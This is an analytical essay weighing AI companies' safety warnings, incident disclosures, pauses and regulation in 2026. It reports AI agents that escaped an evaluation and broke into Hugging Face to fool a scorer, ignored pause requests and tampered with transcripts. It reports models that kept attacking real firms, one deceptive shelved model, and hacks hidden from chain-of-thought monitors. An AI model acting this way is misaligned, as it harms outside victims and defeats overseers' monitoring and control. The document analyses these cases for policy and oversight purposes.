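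A critic can answer that the rules favour Anthropic in particular. Karpf argues that Anthropic wants the government to make everyone adopt the testing and auditing practices it already has. Such a rule would require almost nothing extra of Anthropic, while its competitors would have to change what they do. The industry's opposition is consistent with this version of the theory, but Amodei has also requested things Anthropic had not already been doing, such as a legal limit on how quickly it may use a new model to build the next one, and these requests fit the theory less well.

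Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, argues that restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. Sacks replies to such arguments that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Those would be real drawbacks, but they would count against regulation even if no company hoped to profit from it.

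### Sincere, but in charge

Karpf's main objection is that a person in Amodei's position should not be setting the pace, because his moral concerns will give way whenever they conflict with Anthropic's ambitions. This objection doesn't depend on Amodei having bad motives, and Karpf writes, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the stronger claim that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

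Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. The listing is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity. He thinks a careful company does good by staying at the frontier, which takes a great deal of money, so he could want the listing for safety's sake. The listing is better evidence for Karpf's point about incentives, since Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object if it slows down.

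Karpf also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from people with a stake in Anthropic, he argues, they are not independent. If they earn a fifth as much as Anthropic employees doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

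This is a serious difficulty, but Karpf exaggerates when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a model's release. Karpf is more convincing when he says that companies should not design their own regulator. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be much tougher on AI companies. Using existing powers would not require a bill drafted by Anthropic. The draft that leaked a month after Karpf's article came close to the arrangement he feared, because it would have let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

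If Karpf is right, the important questions are whether someone outside Anthropic can impose a decision the company dislikes, and whether the company could later take that power away. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not change this.

Others suspect that Anthropic wants to be in charge. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later wrote that many people believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging. A rumour can fit someone's reputation and still be false, so this one deserves very little weight unless somebody who was there confirms it.

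### Asking for a pause that cannot happen

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticised Anthropic's June post on different grounds. It argued that a pause would need every major government and company to take part, and that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Nobody could force a large country to stop cheating, even if inspectors caught it. An effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

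Anthropic had promised to research ways of verifying a slowdown. The Internet Governance Project replied that knowing what to do is seldom the obstacle. It had earlier tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that getting rival states to commit was the hard part.

Anthropic's request for a pause that needs the consent of every great power doesn't settle whether the company is sincere. A company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would have a strong reason to make that request, but a sincere company might also make it if it thought only a global pause would work. Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period between models is better evidence of Anthropic's motives because Congress could impose it without consulting China.

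Other parts of the critique are weaker. The Internet Governance Project points out that humanity still exists three years after an open letter called for a pause, but the letter did not predict extinction by 2026. The group also doubts that recursive self-improvement will produce an all-powerful autonomous system. It may be right about that outcome, but by September Amodei was reporting that the process had begun across the industry.

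The group's most original worry is that Anthropic's warnings encourage the US government to treat AI as a weapon. Two days before the June post, President Trump had ordered agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most powerful models, whose developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Internet Governance Project compares this to the government's decades of trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. The restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 later that month fits the comparison well. It gave the government control and Anthropic risked losing customers, which is nearly the reverse of regulatory capture.

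### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows how likely each kind of behaviour would be if a company were acting mainly from one motive. "Marketing" here means winning customers, and "capture" means wanting rules that hurt competitors.

| What the company does | Marketing | Capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says its models are dangerously powerful | Likely | Likely | Likely |
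| Calls for regulation in general terms | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Reports failures that make its product look unreliable | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Keeps warning after customers object | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Asks for small, low-risk rivals to be exempt | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Supports a rule that hurts it more than its rivals | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |

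Most public argument is about the first two rows, which do little to distinguish the motives. Anthropic's conduct in the third row suggests that marketing isn't the full explanation. The fourth row is harder to judge because the public has objected much more loudly than Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic's record on exemptions is mixed, since it supported a generous revenue threshold in California and then drafted a federal bill with a low compute threshold.

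The last row would be the most revealing, but a clear example is hard to find. A waiting period between models would hurt the leading company most if followers could use the time to catch up. If every company had to wait equally long, it might preserve the leader's position. Judging the motive behind such a proposal therefore depends partly on how the wait would apply to each company, which Congress has not yet specified.

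Anthropic's stock market listing gives outsiders another way to judge what its warnings cost it financially. EconoTimes reported that the brokerage Wedbush did not expect Amodei's November essay to make much difference to Anthropic's revenue or computing needs in the near term. If Wedbush is right, the essay cost Anthropic little, and a company with any of these motives could have published it.

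## What it means when a developer reports its own incidents

Incident disclosures usually contain dates, numbers and the names of other people involved, each of which gives somebody a chance to catch a false statement, whereas nobody can check a warning that AI agents might one day escape human control. When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and could have contradicted OpenAI the same day.

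A disclosure is therefore better evidence about AI than a general warning. Its value as evidence about the company's honesty depends on who first knew about the incident, whether the facts would have come out anyway, what the company left out, who checked the account, and what the company gained or lost by giving it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, brought in forensic specialists and told the police, but it did not know whose model was responsible. The breach was still unexplained on 20 July, when Axios reported it in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

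OpenAI came forward the next day and gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing how well several models could hack on a very hard exam called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

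OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered its agents' role the next day.

Hugging Face was the first to know about the break-in, and OpenAI was the first to learn who had done it. But in late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant the team's observations were. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

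The break-in was public before OpenAI said anything, and police and forensic specialists were investigating, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. Admitting it was much better for OpenAI than being caught, so the July announcement is only moderate evidence of candour. The August account is stronger evidence because Hugging Face could hardly have discovered that OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, or that the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

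The August account also contains claims that make OpenAI look good. For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Under the rule US courts apply to confessions, OpenAI's damaging admissions would not make this claim any more credible.

### What the outside investigators could check

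OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

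The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The findings made the incident look much larger, which suggests that the investigation was more than a public relations exercise.

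Wijk and colleagues also corrected the usual explanation, given in many news stories, that the agents had broken in to steal the exam's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they mistakenly believed would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's own account mentions this motive but puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the agents' efforts did not improve their results.

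The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues said that the report disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

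The scope was a more serious limitation because it excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They therefore did not check its most embarrassing claim, that staff had seen warning signs in May, or its most flattering one, that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm its understanding of the incident, but it did so as an adviser to the company.

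The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, and they worried that its summaries made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. The agents had also tampered with small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These problems make the investigators' account of the agents' motives less certain than the basic facts, but they are no reason to doubt that the break-in happened.

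Forlini points out that OpenAI left the exact instructions it gave the agents out of its 37-page technical report, and that Hugging Face's report contained much more technical evidence. The instructions matter because an agent told to win by any means would be less alarming than one that ignored a rule. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by finding that the instructions clearly told the agents to use one specified weakness in each target and said that other approaches would fail.

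OpenAI was embarrassed, and its response to the incident included delaying its largest planned training run. Reporting the incident also let OpenAI call it a "warning shot" for the world and warn that other developers' models would soon be as capable.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

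The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real:

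- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned earlier that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
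- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. The incidents would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time, perhaps for good, if Anthropic had not looked for them. In that respect, Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's. But after OpenAI's announcement, customers and reporters were bound to ask other developers whether anything similar had happened, and it was a good moment to admit to something less serious.

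Anthropic itself compared its incidents with OpenAI's. It listed four differences, all in its own favour, and described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is fair for most of what happened, since the models had false information about where they were. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. Anthropic reported this too, so readers can use its own evidence to dispute its interpretation.

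Anthropic also noted that its newest model had behaved best, though it cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish a trend.

Anthropic did not name the victims, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them, though it promised to release one with light redactions. Irregular helped with the review, but it shared responsibility for the mistake, so it was not neutral. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. When the account came out, though, the only evidence readers had was what the two companies involved had said.

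### Google's accidental penalty

Google disclosed a training mistake that harmed nobody outside the company. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, and developers want to discourage it. But a model penalized for writing about a shortcut may learn to take it without mentioning it, which would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring.

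Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements that fit that explanation. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before.

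If the model produced 100 hacks at the beginning of the run, it would have left 11 unmentioned. If the 26 per cent increase is a fair guide, a similar sample at the end would contain 126 hacks, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

Only Google knew about this training error, and it would almost certainly never have come out if Google had not reported it. The error harmed no one, and the run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, but testers of a finished model would not find an error in an old training run. Outsiders have to trust Google's percentages, although another developer could repeat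 the experiment.

Publishing the result was generous to other researchers, but it required little sacrifice from Google and helped the company justify its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The disclosure is therefore rather weak evidence about Google's character, though it is useful evidence about training.

### Whether the stories could be invented

Outside confirmation makes it very implausible that OpenAI invented the Hugging Face incident. People who think AI companies advertise by frightening the public may suspect that a story about hundreds of agents calling themselves a "swarm" is another such advertisement. But Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and the public five days before OpenAI admitted anything. OpenAI could have staged it only if Hugging Face had lied to the police and three outside researchers had gone along with a fake archive of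 more than 70,000 messages and files.

Exaggeration is harder to rule out. The number of agents is a measurement, but OpenAI's description of them as an "ecosystem" is an interpretation, and anyone choosing quotations from so many messages can find dramatic ones. OpenAI did include less impressive details, reporting that its agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and that some refused to take part.

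The public has less evidence about Anthropic's incidents because it cannot question unnamed victims. But the victims know who they are, and so do Irregular and the people who run the software registry, so inventing the story would be risky. It would also be poor advertising, because Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the company had to admit that it had not noticed for months.

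Confirming that an incident happened does not show how worrying it is. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Regulators would probably want to know those things most, and for now the answers depend largely on what OpenAI chooses to study and publish.

### Why a more careful developer can look worse

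Anthropic, like Google, penalised written reasoning by accident. This happened in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, and was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company for this, and the criticism seems deserved. But a developer that made the same mistake and never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet, would have escaped that criticism.

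This is the problem of selective disclosure. The number of incidents that a developer reports depends on how many it has, how many it detects and how many of those it chooses to publish. Suppose two developers each have 100 failures in a year:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of detected failures reported | 75% | 50% |
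| Failures reported | 60 | 20 |

The careful developer looks three times as bad as the careless one, although the two are equally dangerous. If the careful developer learns from what it finds and halves its failures to 50 the next year, while the careless developer changes nothing, the careful developer will report 30 failures and the careless one 20. The careful developer will still look worse, even though it is now half as dangerous.

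Outsiders can correct for this if they sometimes discover failures independently, for example because a victim comes forward. Suppose they discover ten failures at each company. On average, the careful developer will already have reported six of its ten, and the careless developer two, which suggests reporting rates of about 60 and 20 per cent. Dividing the 60 and 20 reported failures by those rates gives an estimated total of 100 failures at each company. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works less well if victims mostly notice the kinds of failure that developers notice too, because both companies would then seem to report a larger share of their failures than they do.

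There are still too few real incidents for a calculation like this, but it shows what to look for. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, which counts against OpenAI's detection. Anthropic found break-ins that the victims had missed, which counts in favour of its later review but against its monitoring in April. Anthropic also said how many runs it had searched, which makes the six easier to interpret, as they were one in every 23,501. A developer that has announced no incidents should be able to say how many runs it has reviewed, because a clean record means very little if it has reviewed none.

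### Reporting duties in California and New York

A legal duty to report could put honest developers at less of a disadvantage, because careless developers would have to report too. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

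The revenue exemption that Amodei cited applies to only some of the law's requirements. According to a California Assembly analysis, any frontier model developer must report incidents. The law defines these developers by the computing power they use in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and that period can start once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) adds that the act exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

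Whether a developer meets a reporting deadline can depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, which would meet either a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline. But if the sighting in late May had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the 15 days would have run out in June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic published six days after it found its incidents, which would meet the 15-day deadline but miss the 72-hour one, unless it had already told the authorities privately. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers some reason not to look hard for incidents. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to review their test records regularly.

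Neither deadline applies unless the incident meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly's analysis. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's incident might qualify on that ground, but Anthropic's probably would not and Google's almost certainly would not. The law would therefore have let the companies choose whether to disclose much of what the public learned in 2026.

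The public may not see the reports that companies have to make. A digest of the law, *SB 53*, says that the reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The state will publish a summary every year from 2027, but CalMatters (2025) reports that it will be anonymised, so nobody will be able to use it to compare companies. It could still show how much companies keep to themselves if, for example, it listed 20 incidents in a year when developers had announced only five. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

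A legal duty to report can also make each report weaker evidence that the company is honest. Among 100 honest companies and 100 evasive ones, each with one incident, perhaps 60 of the honest companies and 20 of the evasive ones would report voluntarily, so a company that reported would have a 75 per cent chance of being honest. If the law threatened fines, perhaps 95 and 85 would report, and the chance would fall to 53 per cent. However, the public would hear about 180 incidents instead of 80.

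A legal duty to report makes concealment stronger evidence that a company is evasive. Under the voluntary system, 40 honest and 80 evasive companies stay silent, so a company caught hiding an incident has a 33 per cent chance of being honest. Under the duty, only 5 honest and 15 evasive companies stay silent, so the chance drops to 25 per cent. A company that wants credit for candour would have to do more than the law requires, for example by reporting incidents below the legal threshold or by letting outside investigators choose what to examine.

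## What the companies did after they warned

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their work, let in outside evaluators and signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They also released new frontier models, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether a company that did not believe its own warnings would have done the same.

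| Act | Cost to the company | Who can verify it | How easily the company can reverse it | Would an insincere company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | About two weeks of some reinforcement learning | OpenAI staff | Very easily; it is over | Yes, after a public break-in |
| OpenAI publishes figures on its faster research, 6 September | Some embarrassment | OpenAI staff | It cannot take them back | Possibly |
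| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days of frontier work | OpenAI staff | Very easily; it is over | Probably |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Sales from an October launch | Anyone can see that no launch followed; only insiders see the tests | Easily; a successor came out in November | Probably |
| Companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | Little so far | Outside auditors, from the end of December | Easily; it is voluntary | Yes |
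| Anthropic admits METR staff, announced 15 October | Privacy, staff time, unwelcome reports | METR, which can publish | Easily, but in public view | Less likely |
| OpenAI admits four assessors, mid-November | Much the same | The assessors | Easily, but in public view | Possibly, once Anthropic had |
| Anthropic delays pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks on one training run | Anthropic staff, perhaps METR | Within days | Possibly |
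| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, announced 30 November | Sales of those models | Anyone | Within days | Possibly |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research, announced 30 November | Two weeks of faster research per model | Anthropic staff, perhaps METR | Easily; it is an experiment | Probably |
| Anthropic moves over 100 more technical staff to safety and security, announced 30 November | Slower capabilities work | Anthropic staff, perhaps METR | Over weeks or months | Less likely |
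| Both companies release new frontier models, September and November | None; they earn revenue | Anyone | With difficulty, once customers rely on them | Yes |
| Anthropic lists its shares, 19 November | None; it raises about $81 billion | Anyone | Hardly at all | Yes |

The companies could end most of their acts of restraint within days, and outsiders often could not verify them. The releases and the share sale were public and are much harder to undo.

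### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the company's slowdown: the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence of "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Axios described the slowdown more narrowly, as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

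OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after the announcement. The release could be consistent with the pause, because a developer can spend two weeks repairing its safeguards and then go ahead, but the pause can't have delayed the product for long. Hugging Face, the police and the press were all asking how OpenAI's agents had got out, so the company would have needed to do something like pause whatever it believed about the long-term danger.

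The second pause went further. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company already knew from the July incident that isolated computing environments could not contain such models on their own. A second break-in would have been a legal and commercial disaster, so self-interest is enough to explain the eleven-day pause. The pause also shows that OpenAI can stop its frontier training when it wants to, although the company says competition leaves it little choice.

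On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that a framework was still in preparation. OpenAI resumed training under this unfinished standard three days after publishing the guidelines.

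The same day, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

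Shelving GPT-6.1 was a bigger sacrifice than either pause, since OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date. But businesses don't want to buy software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a competently managed company that didn't mean its warnings would probably have held it back too. The decision suggests that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI even when rivals are close behind, but it is weaker evidence about the company's motives.

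### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and so postponed the run until at least January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

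Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. His group, the AI Futures Project, used a quantitative model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research to estimate how much later certain milestones would arrive under each of Anthropic's measures. The medians come from wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

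The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its scientists can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use what they find when the run begins. In Lifland's model, each day of delay to the run gives the world about an extra hour and a half.

Both men could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's next product might reach customers weeks late, which matters in a close commercial race, while the company's progress towards much more dangerous systems hardly changes. This also limits what the delay can prove, because if Anthropic soon catches up with where it would have been, it has given up some sales but very little of its position.

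Lifland's figure also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic said it was seeking, which was better security. If that security prevents someone from stealing the weights of a very powerful model, the six weeks were worthwhile even if they postponed nothing. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether that has happened, because a successful defence leaves little visible evidence.

They can't easily tell whether the delay is real, either. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public statement. That is reasonable, since hundreds of Anthropic's staff had signed the July letter. The METR employees now working inside the company might also notice.

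Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, to $98.85. The rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, which was about $1.8 trillion at that price. AI shares were volatile at the time, and the rise may have had other causes. Still, there is no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

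### The 14-day wait and the other November steps

Anthropic also promised not to use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research into more capable models in the first 14 days after training it. The law Amodei proposes in the same essay would require 60 to 90 days.

Lifland considers this the more useful of the two measures, provided that Anthropic keeps it up. He estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of accelerating progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found with the same model that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

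A short wait applied to every new model has more effect than a long postponement. Each generation helps to build the next, so a delay to one also delays those after it, and the delays accumulate. The delays remain modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had written about in September.

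The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström sharply criticized the 14-day promise. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had said that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level that worries him, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

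The promise also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training has finished, and the wording that Häggström quotes does not mention an outside check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests how to add one. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, the developer would send an auditor its "hash", a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash. The developer could not backdate the wait or substitute another version, and the auditor would not need a copy of the model. Anthropic could adopt a similar procedure without waiting for Congress.

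Parekh lists other steps that had attracted less attention. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

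Of the actions listed, the staff moves are probably the best evidence of sincerity. People who can improve a frontier model are among an AI company's scarcest resources, and moving them to other work helps its rivals. But Anthropic needs better classifiers to resume its releases, so some of the reassigned staff may be doing work that also helps its sales.

Mowshowitz was not persuaded by Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes gives something up in the near term to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. This makes it hard to judge a company's character from its sacrifices, because a pause that looks generous may be one that a regulator, an insurer or a nervous customer had already made unavoidable.

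### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic kept its September promise about embedded evaluators within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that six METR staff members had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed about a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters because the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident left out several of the most important questions.

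An insincere company would have good reason to avoid all this, because evaluators who work in its building and talk to its staff are likely to hear things management would rather keep quiet, and their complaints carry more weight than a journalist's. METR has already shown some independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. A company can accept that criticism fairly easily, and a harder test will come when evaluators find something that could delay an important model.

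OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence than Anthropic's because Altman had publicly promised to do the same, and backing out would have looked terrible. From the public's point of view this hardly matters, because the assessors have access even if OpenAI let them in to avoid embarrassment.

The White House accord required less of the companies and came after an awkward fortnight. Two days after Amodei's September essay, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech writes that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the essay, though both had endorsed it. They had risked nothing by endorsing Amodei but might have risked a lot by contradicting the president, so their silence is more informative than their endorsements.

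On 29 September the companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump. VandeHei and Allen call the accord an agreement to "self-police" and note that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The details came on 3 December, when, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what standards they should check against.

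Nearly any company would have signed, because the commitments were voluntary, competitors were signing too, and refusing would have meant a quarrel with the president.

### What they carried on doing

On 6 September, OpenAI published Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed and a second post reporting how much faster its own research had become. Constantin (2026) discusses the two posts together in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. In January, the median researcher had used coding agents in modest amounts. By mid-August, that researcher was spending over $600 a day on them at list prices, and the top tenth were spending over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively.

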